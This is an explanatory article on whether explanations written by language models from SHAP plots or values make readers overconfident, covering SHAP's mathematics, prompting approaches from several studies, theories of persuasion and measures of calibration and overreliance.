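# Do explanations written by language models make readers of SHAP plots overconfident?

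## SHAP plots and the text that language models write from them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. A loan model, for example, might take in an applicant's income, savings and job history, which are called features, and return the probability that the bank approves the loan. For a single prediction, SHAP gives each feature a positive or negative number for how far it moved the model's output up or down. The list of these numbers is called a feature attribution, and analysts usually draw it as a chart called a SHAP plot.

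Many people find SHAP plots hard to read. Since about 2023, researchers have tried giving the numbers, or a picture of the plot, to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and showing readers the text it writes. The text may well help people understand the prediction. It may also make them more confident in the prediction than is justified, and more confident than the plot alone would have made them. A direct test would give some readers a SHAP plot and others the LLM's text, ask how confident they are in the predictions, and compare their answers with whether the predictions were right. Few studies do all of this, so most of the evidence addresses only part of the question.

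### How SHAP splits a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a formula from cooperative game theory, the study of how players should share what they earn together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as their earnings. Dividing the output among the features is difficult because what each one adds usually depends on which others are already included.

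Suppose a loan model has only two features, a permanent job and savings. Its output is 0.30 when neither feature is known, 0.50 when only the job is known, 0.40 when only savings are known, and 0.70 when both are known. The job's contribution to the rise from 0.30 to 0.70 depends on the order in which the features are added. It is 0.20 if the job comes first and 0.30 if it comes after savings. The job's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over every possible order.

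| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| B first, then A | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

So A has a SHAP value of 0.25 and B has 0.15. For any number of features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

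Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in output when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, every fraction is one half, so a plain average was enough above.

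The values also add up. If $\phi_0$ is the output with no features known (the base value), then

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

or, for the loan, 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70. Lundberg and Lee call this additive property "local accuracy". They set two further requirements. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. Only one additive attribution meets all three requirements, and it is the Shapley one.

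Most models cannot run with a blank input, so when some features are unknown, Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output across cases that share the known features. With no known features, this is the model's average output. In practice, software often simplifies the calculation by treating the features as independent of each other, an assumption that *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) describes as potentially unrealistic. The averages can then include people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work history. The number of groups of features also doubles with each added feature, so a loan model with 20 features has over a million groups. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore only estimate the values, though a faster exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

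Averaging also loses information. In the loan example, the job raises the output by 0.20 on its own and by 0.30 alongside savings, but never by its SHAP value of 0.25. Together, the two features raise the output by 0.40, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits that extra 0.10 equally between them. Neither a reader nor an LLM can recover this interaction from 0.25 and 0.15 alone.

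### Waterfall plots and beeswarm plots

A waterfall plot draws the SHAP values for one prediction. It starts at the bottom with the base value and has one row per feature, with a red bar if the feature raised the output and a blue bar if it lowered it. The SHAP software package puts the largest contributions at the top. For the loan, the lower row would be a red bar for savings running from 0.30 to 0.45, and the row above it a longer red bar for the job running from 0.45 to 0.70. The model's output with savings alone was 0.40, not the 0.45 where the bars meet, although that point looks like a stage the prediction passed through.

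SHAP's documentation page for the waterfall plot uses a model that predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and it warns that the horizontal axis for this type of classifier is in log-odds. On that scale, a probability of 0.5 is 0 and a probability of 0.70 is about 0.85. A newcomer who reads the bars as percentage points will misinterpret them. By default, the plot also shows at most ten rows, with the least important features combined into one.

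One person in that example had a capital gain of $2,174, which sharply lowered the predicted chance of a high income. This looks odd, and the waterfall plot cannot explain it because it covers only one person and does not show what a different capital gain would have done. A chart of many people's SHAP values for capital gain shows that small gains lower the predicted chance of a high income more than having none at all. Explaining that pattern would still require a closer look at the data.

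A beeswarm plot covers a whole dataset. Each feature still has a row, but the row now contains one dot for every case in the data. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value for that case, and its colour shows the value of the feature, for instance blue for a young person and red for an old one. Where many cases have similar SHAP values, the dots pile up. If the loan model had scored a thousand applicants, the 0.25 from the example would be one of a thousand dots in the row for jobs, and the plot would not mark which one. On SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, age is the most important feature on average, and the blue dots are on the side of lower predicted income. By default, the software ranks features by the mean size of their SHAP values, so a feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people can still rank low.

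Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) point out in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that beeswarm plots are hard for managers and other non-specialists to read because they use position and colour to show importance, direction, size and density all at once. Two simpler charts are also common. A bar plot can show just the average size of each feature's SHAP values across the data, and a force plot shows the contributions to a single prediction along one line.

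A waterfall plot, a force plot or a bar plot for a single case explains one prediction, which may be right or wrong, so a reader can be overconfident in that prediction. A beeswarm plot covers many cases. It can make a reader more or less confident in the model generally, but it doesn't present a single prediction to accept or reject.

### Writing from a table of SHAP values

LLMs more commonly write the text from the SHAP values than from the plot. A program calculates the values, puts them in a table or list, and sends them to an LLM with instructions.

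Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, using a system called XAIstories. Their prompt first describes the dataset, what the model predicts and what each feature means. It then explains how SHAP works and gives the predicted class and whether that prediction was correct. Next, it requests a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have predicted this outcome. The story must draw on the largest SHAP values, cover only the most important features, end with a summary and stay within eight sentences. The prompt ends with the table of each feature's value and SHAP value.

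One of their examples is a loan application with 20 features, which the model rejected. GPT-4 wrote a story that the applicant's overdrawn account was the largest negative contributor, and it also mentioned unemployment and low savings. It said the applicant owned their home, although the table lists the housing as rented. The story turns a row of bars into a description of a person in financial trouble, which presumably makes it readable but also goes beyond what the SHAP values contain.

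Explingo, a program built on GPT-4o (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), uses a simpler prompt. It picks the features with the largest SHAP values, in order of size, and writes each as a triple of name, value and contribution. In a house-price example, the first triple is a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of 16,382.07, and the second is a second floor of 983 square feet with a contribution of 16,216.99. One line of the prompt explains this format, and another states that the model predicts house prices, so the LLM can infer that the contributions are in dollars. The resulting text attributes about $16,400 of the predicted price to the living area and about $16,200 to the second floor.

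For the two-feature loan, the same method would send the LLM something like (job, permanent, 0.25) and (savings, yes, 0.15), plus a sentence explaining that the model predicts the chance of approval. The LLM might write that the permanent job raised the predicted chance of approval by 25 percentage points and the savings raised it by 15. This is accurate, but the house-price prompt leaves out the base value and the final prediction, both of which a waterfall plot shows. If the loan text were written the same way, a reader couldn't tell whether the applicant's predicted chance of approval was 0.70 or 0.45.

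A user of Explingo writes around three to five sample narratives, and the LLM imitates their style. The samples that Zytek and colleagues wrote differ in ways that seem small. One attributes a reduction of about $12,000 in a house's *predicted price* to its smaller living space. In another, a house "is cheaper because it has less above ground living space". The first describes the model's prediction and gives the effect in dollars. The second gives the size of the living space but not how much it changed the price, and it reads as a claim about the housing market.

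### Writing from a picture of the plot

The other way is to give the LLM a finished plot. Truss and colleagues gave images of seven visualizations to GPT-5.6 Sol, which can read pictures as well as text. Two were SHAP plots. One showed how a single patient's attributes shifted a predicted risk of death, and the other was a beeswarm plot about manufacturing quality. The other five visualizations used different explanation methods.

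The same prompt, used every time, asked for six parts: what the AI is for, what type of visualization this is, how to read it, what it shows in this instance, an example or analogy, and what it means in practice. Much of each text therefore explains how to read the chart, which an LLM given a list of triples would have little reason to do. Each LLM received the image and a written description of the model, the task, the data, the explanation method and the model's performance. The researchers compared six LLMs on all seven images, graded the results against answer keys and kept the LLM with the fewest errors. Participants then saw its text, unedited, directly beneath the plot.

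Giving the LLM a picture of the plot works for any chart someone already has, without access to the model or the data. But the LLM then has to recover from pixels what a table would have given it directly. This may not matter much for a waterfall plot with printed numbers. In a beeswarm plot, the individual SHAP values are unlabeled dots, and the LLM can do little more than describe the overall shape. Truss and colleagues separate two questions: whether the plot faithfully represents the model, and whether the LLM faithfully puts the plot into words. Both questions apply to tables too, but with a table anyone can check the second by comparing its numbers with those in the text.

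The two routes also tend to lead to different comparisons. Truss and colleagues added text to a plot that stayed on the screen. In a survey on loan decisions, Martens and colleagues had people answer questions from either a SHAP plot or a story, so the story replaced the plot. If readers turn out to be more confident in the second kind of study, this could be partly because they have no plot to check the text against.

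### What goes into the prompt besides SHAP values

Feature descriptions are nearly unavoidable, because a raw column name means nothing to an outsider. Length limits are also common. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used the table route to explain forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, and limited the text to six bullet points and 200 words. A limit like that forces the LLM to leave features out. A waterfall plot with ten rows also leaves out individual features, but it includes a bar for their combined contribution.

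Information about accuracy is especially important, and the studies differ in how much of it they include. The electricity prompt gave the model's average errors on past weeks and told the LLM that the reader needs to understand both why the model made this forecast and how much confidence the forecast deserves. Truss and colleagues asked for any relevant accuracy improvements, and three of their seven texts included performance information from the original studies. Martens and colleagues went furthest by including whether each prediction was correct, which is possible with historical data but not for a loan the bank hasn't decided on yet. The sample prompt for Explingo has nothing about accuracy.

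None of this information comes from SHAP, and a standard SHAP plot doesn't show it. If a reader sees a plot and then becomes more confident after reading a text that includes the model's track record, either the reasons in the text or the track record may have caused the increase. Extra confidence that comes from the track record might be reasonable. A fair comparison would put the same accuracy figures next to the plot.

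### What SHAP values leave open

SHAP values account for the output a model gave, and they add up to that output even when it is wrong. One of the electricity forecasts that Lukassen and colleagues print in full, for a week in November 2009, started from a base value of 177.37 kilowatt-hours. The time of year added 24.03, the household's consumption six weeks earlier subtracted 13.50, the previous week's consumption subtracted 11.75, and six smaller contributions brought the forecast to 175.44. The household actually used 208.20, and the SHAP values gave no indication that the forecast was too low.

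GPT-4o's text for the same forecast reports the main contributions correctly, then says that the reader can reasonably trust the prediction and should allow a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours either way. The forecast was off by nearly 33. The figure of 25 came from the prompt and was the forecasting model's typical error, but individual errors can be larger, and the reader can't tell from the text that this was one of the worse weeks.

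Attribution scores also often leave out how uncertain the model is about the case at hand, as *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* notes, so two predictions can have near-identical waterfall plots even when one rests on thousands of similar cases and the other on a handful. The SHAP values can be fragile too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) compares the SHAP value for one patient's age with the values for the 50 most similar patients. Some are positive and some negative, even among patients of almost the same age. SHAP values can be stable only where the model is stable, and models rarely come with a guarantee of stability. A sentence like "her age raised her risk" could therefore describe one prediction correctly but still be a poor guide to how the model treats age.

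Readers can also mistake a SHAP plot for a description of cause and effect. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, simulates a company that wants to predict which subscribers will renew. Because the data are simulated, the true effect of every feature is known. SHAP showed that customers who reported more bugs got higher predictions, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into bugs reduced it. This happened because people who need the product use it more, so they find and report more bugs. Discounts slightly increased renewals, but the sales staff gave the biggest ones to customers who seemed likely to leave, so the model predicted lower renewal for customers with large discounts. SHAP described the model correctly in both cases, but a manager who read the plot as advice would have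 cut the discounts.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues take the criticism further. They argue that Shapley values have mathematical problems as a measure of feature importance, that fixing these problems introduces complications such as causal reasoning, and that the values don't naturally suit what people want from an explanation. Even if that is too harsh, written explanations make the causal problem worse, because it is hard to describe a chart in sentences without using causal words like "because". In an example from Martens and colleagues, GPT-4 explained why a model expected a student to fail mathematics by suggesting that the student's poor health could be affecting their ability to focus. That is a sensible guess, but it isn't in the SHAP values.

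Without this information, a reader can use a plot or a text only to judge whether the model's reasons are sensible. If a loan model relies heavily on whether the applicant has a telephone, a loan officer may well decide to look again. This judgement takes knowledge that neither format supplies, and it is an imperfect check even for someone who has that knowledge. The November electricity forecast was well off even though cold weather is a good reason to expect higher use, and bug reports helped the model predict a renewal even though they look like a bad reason to expect one. A SHAP plot or a written explanation therefore supports confidence in a prediction only as far as the reader can judge the reasons, and turning the bars into sentences does not by itself give the reader more information for judging them.

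## Three views of what written explanations do to confidence

Text that only restates SHAP values may still change readers' confidence, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the text lets readers understand what the plot already showed, so any extra trust is justified. Others think fluent prose seems credible whether or not anyone has checked it. In older research, explanations of every kind made people follow a model more, which suggests that having an explanation matters more than whether it is a chart or a paragraph.

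### Text helps people understand the model's reasons

AI researchers often design explanations for their own needs, such as finding errors in a model. Martens and colleagues argue that this leaves out most of the people who have to use the explanations. A SHAP plot gives some weight to every feature, and a model may have dozens or hundreds. Before a loan officer can act on the plot, somebody has to identify the features that matter and work out how they fit together.

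Martens and colleagues point to projects in finance and fraud detection where researchers wrote descriptions by hand to go with SHAP output. When no expert does this, users have to come up with a story themselves, which is harder. So if GPT-4 doesn't write the story about a rejected applicant, an untrained reader may improvise one from the bars. A data scientist surveyed by Martens and colleagues commented that checking a finished story against the numbers is easier than building one from scratch. They also cite research on science communication in which non-experts took in narratives faster than logical or scientific descriptions, however much they already knew about the topic.

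Better understanding could justify more trust because people tend to be wary of models they don't understand, even models known to improve decisions. Suppose a loan model is right 85% of the time, but an officer who can't make sense of its plots thinks it is right 60% of the time. If written explanations raise the officer's estimate to 80%, the officer trusts the model much more and is also closer to the truth.

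There is also a legal argument for written explanations. Martens and colleagues quote the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data-protection law, which calls for "clear and plain language and, additionally, where appropriate, visualisation". A SHAP plot alone would probably not meet that standard. But the law treats visualisation as an addition to plain language, so it supports putting text beside a plot at least as well as replacing the plot with text. It also calls only for clarity, and a clear explanation can still leave a reader too confident in a wrong prediction.

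None of this would help if the LLM made up reasons for the model's predictions. Some systems ask an LLM to explain a prediction directly, but Zytek and colleagues have it reword the output of an established method. They claim only that some readers may prefer explanations in prose. Truss and colleagues also favour rewording over direct explanation, because an LLM explaining a model on its own has no feature attributions to keep it faithful to that model.

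Truss and colleagues expect text to reduce the effort of combining the many signals in a plot, but they note that understanding a model can also lower trust, for instance when readers learn that it relies on a coincidental pattern in its data. A loan officer should trust a model less after learning from the text that it relied on something like a missing telephone. In their experiment, ratings of understanding and trust rose together, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could have raised both by creating an illusion of understanding.

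### Fluent text seems credible

Martens and colleagues count persuasiveness among the benefits of narratives. They asked GPT-4 to keep to a length limit and end with a summary, and they note that both can make a narrative more persuasive.

Lukassen and colleagues see this as a reason for concern. Developers usually grade written explanations on qualities such as coherence and plausibility. Fluency, clear structure and accessible language help a text score well, but people also rely on these features when they judge credibility without checking. Improving a text on such measures may therefore make it more persuasive without improving anyone's decisions. Lukassen and colleagues also worry that an LLM that faithfully describes the SHAP values for an unusual input can make the prediction sound sensible when a warning would be more useful. They offer both ideas as hypotheses about people, since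 the readers in their experiments were LLMs.

The first view draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory of persuasion. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but can't examine every message carefully. "Elaboration" is how much a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. It depends on the person's motivation, which is higher when the issue matters to them, and their ability, which is higher when they know more about it. When both are high, people take the "central route" and judge the arguments on their merits. When either is low, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as whether the source seems to be an expert.

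Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and relates each question to what they know. The other doesn't know the material, or doesn't care, and relies on rules such as "the answer is seldom 'a'." The second student may still understand and remember every question. Similarly, a loan officer could recall that savings raised the predicted chance of approval by 15 percentage points, yet accept the prediction because the text sounded professional.

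Even the number of arguments can be a cue. In another of their examples, a cigarette advert lists twenty reasons to buy a brand, and non-smoking teenagers like the brand a little more simply because there are so many reasons. Six bullet points about an electricity forecast, or a waterfall plot with ten bars, could work the same way.

The theory doesn't clearly support Lukassen and colleagues, though. Petty and Cacioppo list comprehensibility among the things that make careful thought possible, and say that people who want to examine a message but lack the ability may have to rely on cues. A loan officer who can't read a SHAP plot is in that position, and a clear text might lead the officer to examine the basis for the model's prediction more closely.

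According to the theory, closer examination makes good arguments more convincing and bad ones less so. If text encourages scrutiny, it should therefore raise confidence when the model's reasons are good and lower it when they are bad. If it works as a cue, it should raise confidence in both cases. The theory also allows for an intermediate case, in which people think hard but something steers them towards thoughts that support the argument. A text explaining why the model rejected an applicant might do this by giving readers reasons for rejection.

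Petty and Cacioppo add that attitudes based on cues fade sooner and predict behaviour less well than attitudes based on arguments. So a text could raise trust ratings on a questionnaire without much effect on later decisions. But the effect has less time to fade when a loan officer decides immediately after reading.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) bases a related argument on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002, using a procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Later they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism,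 read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Across variations of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated their understanding before reading any explanation, so applying the illusion to SHAP texts takes an extra assumption. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests one, that the illusion could grow when a source gives people a shallow explanation that they believe is deep. A text based on SHAP values is shallow in this sense, because the values don't show how the model combined the features. Someone who can retell the applicant's story may mistake that for knowing how the model works.

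The illusion is also about confidence in one's own understanding, not in a prediction. He and colleagues connect the two by arguing that people who think they understand a model then overestimate what it can do. They studied chat assistants that explained a loan model, and they describe such interfaces as persuasive technology. They argue that better conversation can make explanations more plausible without helping anyone recognise bad advice, and they propose the illusion as a likely cause of the overreliance they observed.

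### Explanations of any kind make people follow the model

He and colleagues also saw overreliance among people who used a dashboard of charts and other standard explanations, including SHAP. This fits research from before LLMs were used to explain SHAP results. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported that explanations made people accept more of an AI system's incorrect recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. This is less surprising given that a method like SHAP explains wrong outputs as readily as right ones, so a person trying to check a prediction is given reasons to agree with it, whether in a chart or in text.

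*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) proposes cognitive forcing functions to reduce overreliance. These are changes to the procedure that push people to think about the advice and its explanation, such as having them make their own decision before seeing the model's answer. He et al. cite this work as showing that such changes can reduce overreliance. If so, part of the problem is that people engage little with explanations by default, and rewriting the explanation may not fix that.

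People may also trust numbers more than they should. Truss and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ehsan, Passi and colleagues in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. The precise values on a waterfall plot could have a similar effect to fluent prose. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which people made less accurate decisions when given explanations from SHAP and similar methods than when given the raw data alone.

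A meta-analysis that Truss and colleagues cite, however, found that explanations improved people's performance overall, although the effect seems to depend on the task, the type of explanation and the user's expertise. Following a model more often can also help if the additional agreement is mostly with correct predictions.

The three studies from 2021 give reason to doubt that a plot is a neutral baseline. None of them compared a SHAP plot with an LLM's text, so they leave open whether prose makes matters worse, as He and colleagues found it did when an LLM ran the conversation. The 2021 studies also expose a weakness in experiments that compare only text and plots. If both groups were equally overconfident, the researchers would miss it unless a further group saw the predictions without any explanation.

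### Where the views disagree

All three views could be partly right, since a written explanation might help someone understand a prediction and also seem more credible than it should. But they imply different experimental results.

If readers don't understand the text better than the plot, greater understanding can't explain why they trust the model more, and the case for earned trust fails. Even if they do understand the text better, their trust may not be earned, because someone can understand a text and still accept its conclusion without weighing the reasons.

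The source of higher trust is harder to establish. A questionnaire can show that people who feel they understand more also trust more, but people under an illusion of understanding would give the same answers. A better check, based on Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, would ask readers to rate their understanding, explain the prediction in their own words, and then rate their understanding again. A sharp drop in the ratings would point to an illusion.

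The most direct way to distinguish the three views is to look at how people respond to wrong predictions. If trust is earned, people who read the text should reject wrong predictions at least as often as people who see the plot. If fluency persuades them, they should follow wrong predictions more often than people who see the plot. If format is secondary, both groups should follow wrong predictions about equally often, and more often than people who get no explanation.

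Those who attribute overconfidence to fluency would expect a more polished or assertive text to raise confidence even when it reports the same SHAP values, while those who think format is secondary would expect a small effect at most. Clearer wording could also raise confidence by improving understanding, so researchers testing style would also need to measure comprehension.

The views also differ on what happens when the text is wrong. GPT-4 wrote that a loan applicant owned their home when they rented it. A reader using the story to examine the model's reasons might notice the error, at least if they had the applicant's data, and should then trust the story less. A reader judging the story by how well it read would probably keep trusting it. Errors like this are a particular problem for the idea that trust is earned, because a reader who carefully follows an incorrect text ends up with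 a false picture of the model.

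## Measuring whether confidence is warranted

A loan officer who feels more confident after reading a written explanation may be more confident that they understand the model's reasons, that the prediction is correct, or that their own decision is right. Each kind of confidence needs a different check, and researchers who only ask "How confident are you?" can't tell which kind they measured.

### Confidence in what?

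A reader's confidence that they understand a model is warranted if they can pass a test on how it works. A researcher could change one feature, such as an applicant's savings, and ask the reader whether the model's output would rise or fall. Lukassen and colleagues set a task like this for their LLM readers. But someone could pass every such test and still not know whether a particular prediction is right.

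Confidence in a prediction should match how often the model is right. If an officer gives each of 100 predictions an 80% chance of being right, about 80 of them should be. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter idea from earlier research, that trust is warranted only if what the user expects of an AI system matches what it can do. If the system changes and the user's trust doesn't, the trust wasn't warranted. An officer who gave 80% to the predictions of every model would fail this test, even if one of the models happened to be right 80% of the time.

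Whether readers' confidence in their own decisions is warranted depends on how often those decisions are right. This confidence can rise while confidence in the model's prediction falls. An officer who is 90% sure that a prediction is wrong, and rejects it, has 90% confidence in the decision and 10% in the prediction. Experiments often ask only about the decision. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), people chose an answer and then rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 7. If an explanation raised these ratings, readers could have become surer about either following the model or overruling it.

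### Why a rise in confidence proves nothing alone

An invented experiment shows how the measures work. A model predicts whether each of 100 past borrowers repaid a loan, and 70 of its predictions are right. One group of readers sees SHAP plots and another reads an LLM's text. For each borrower, readers in both groups state the probability that the prediction is right, then accept or reject it. There are only two outcomes, so rejecting a wrong prediction gives the correct answer. The table shows the average reader in each group.

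| | Plot readers | Text readers |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 30) | 15 | 21 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 71 | 72 |
| Mean stated probability that the prediction is right | 70% | 82% |

The overconfidence gap is the mean stated probability minus the share of predictions that were right:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

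Here $p_i$ is the probability the reader gave that prediction *i* was right, and $y_i$ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The gap is zero for the plot readers and 12 percentage points for the text readers, so the text readers are overconfident in the predictions.

The 12-point difference between the groups would not have been enough to show overconfidence. If the plot readers had said 58% and the text readers 70%, the difference would be the same, but the plot readers would be underconfident and the text readers' confidence would be warranted. In both cases, readers would probably give the text higher scores on a questionnaire about trust.

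Readers of SHAP plots could well be underconfident, since people often underuse good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI was right and a person's first judgment was wrong, the person switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases. The analysis covered advice without explanations, so it can't show how confident people are after seeing a SHAP plot, but it makes it risky to treat every rise in trust as a problem.

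The gap has a weakness of its own, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A reader might give half of the predictions a 90% chance of being right and the other half 50%, when 70% of each half are right. The average is 70%, so the gap is zero, although every single probability is off by 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, by stated probability, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

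$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr|$$

Bin *b* contains $n_b$ predictions, with a mean stated probability of $\bar p_b$ and a share $\bar y_b$ that were right. For this reader, the ECE is 0.20. ECE uses the absolute difference between $\bar p_b$ and $\bar y_b$, so it measures the size of the errors but not whether the reader is overconfident or underconfident. It is also unreliable with few decisions. If someone judges 15 predictions, spread evenly over five bins, the share of right answers in each bin can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated reader will seem to make errors. Researchers can pool many readers to avoid this, but the pooled figure may hide that one group is overconfident and another underconfident.

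Good calibration may also be of little use. If a model gets 70 of 100 predictions right, a reader who reports 70% confidence in every prediction has a gap of zero and an ECE of zero, but cannot tell which 30 predictions to reject.

### Accepting right and wrong predictions

The overreliance rate looks at what readers do with the wrong predictions:

$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions accepted}}{\text{all wrong predictions}}$$

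In the invented experiment, plot readers accept 15 of the model's 30 wrong predictions (50%), and text readers accept 21 (70%). Accuracy only rises from 71% to 72%, because the text readers accept seven more right predictions as well as six more wrong ones. A researcher who reported only accuracy would miss a large change in behaviour.

Whether the change is bad depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often the model is right. If following a wrong prediction does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the plot readers' 15 errors of the first kind and 14 of the second give a weighted total of 44, against 49 for the text readers. If only half of the predictions were right, and readers accepted the same shares of right and wrong ones as before, 65% of the plot readers' decisions would be correct, compared with 60% of the text readers'. A text that encourages agreement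 can therefore look helpful in an experiment with an accurate model, even though it would do harm with a worse one.

A real experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had results somewhat like those of the invented one. It compared AI advice with and without natural-language explanations. The explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But people overrode 40.0% of the incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a moderate fall in overriding to a small rise. The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The experiment did not include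 SHAP plots, so it shows only that appropriate reliance can improve overall without people getting better at detecting errors.

### Willingness to accept and ability to discriminate

Text readers could accept more wrong predictions because they have become worse at spotting them, or because they have become readier to accept predictions in general. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each prediction strikes the reader as more or less convincing, that right predictions are more convincing on average, and that the reader accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average right prediction and the average wrong one. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a study of AI decision support, calculates them as

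$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[Z(H) + Z(F)\bigr]$$

*H* is the share of right predictions that the reader accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong predictions that the reader accepts, which is the overreliance rate. *Z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. A reader with a criterion of zero has no bias towards accepting or rejecting predictions, while a negative criterion indicates a bias towards accepting them.

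| | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot readers | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Text readers | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.90 |

Sensitivity falls slightly, while the criterion shifts a lot. If the text had changed only the criterion, overreliance would still have risen from 50% to about 68.5%, so nearly all of the increase comes from greater willingness to accept.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) treat over- and underreliance as signs that people can't distinguish correct from wrong advice. Both groups here have that difficulty, since a sensitivity of 0.84 is not high, but it doesn't explain why the groups differ.

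Greater willingness to accept predictions isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Since 70% of the predictions are right, a reader who can't easily tell right predictions from wrong ones should lean towards accepting them. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the plot readers would make the most correct decisions with a criterion of about −1.0. They would then accept 72% of the wrong predictions, and 73% of their decisions would be correct. So a high overreliance rate can be the best result available to a reader who is poor at spotting errors. The text readers' stated confidence of 82% is harder to defend, because the model is right only 70% of the time, whatever threshold they use.

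These figures depend on the bell curves for right and wrong predictions having the same width. Subtracting *F* from *H* instead gives 0.30 for the plot readers and 0.20 for the text readers, a drop in discrimination of a third, compared with a tenth for *d′*. Yes-or-no answers can't settle which measure is closer to the truth. Ratings with several levels can help, because they show how a reader would behave at several thresholds.

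### What a rating from 1 to 5 can show

If readers rate their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5, a researcher can calculate *H* and *F* as if readers had accepted only the predictions rated 5, then those rated 4 or 5, and so on. Plotting *H* against *F* for these thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the ratings separate right predictions from wrong ones no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that they separate them perfectly.

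Somers' D contains the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. It pairs every right prediction with every wrong one:

$$D = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_R\, n_W} = 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$$

In this formula, $n_R$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, $n_c$ is the number of pairs in which the right prediction has the higher rating, and $n_d$ is the number in which the wrong one does. For example, if a reader rates three right predictions 5, 4 and 3, and two wrong ones 4 and 2, the right prediction has the higher rating in four of the six pairs, the wrong one does in one, and one pair is tied. D is therefore 3/6, or 0.5, and the AUC is 0.75. A negative D means the reader tends to be surer of wrong predictions than of right ones. With only two levels, accept and reject, D is *H* minus *F*.

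Somers' D uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter what a 4 means to the reader, as long as it means more confidence than a 3. But the overconfidence gap needs a probability, and there is more than one way to convert a rating into one. Dividing 4 by 5 gives 80%, while spreading the scale evenly from 0% for a 1 to 100% for a 5 gives 75%. If the model is right 78% of the time, a reader who always answers 4 is overconfident by the first conversion and underconfident by the second. Labels such as "fairly confident" don't solve this, because people attach different probabilities to the same words.

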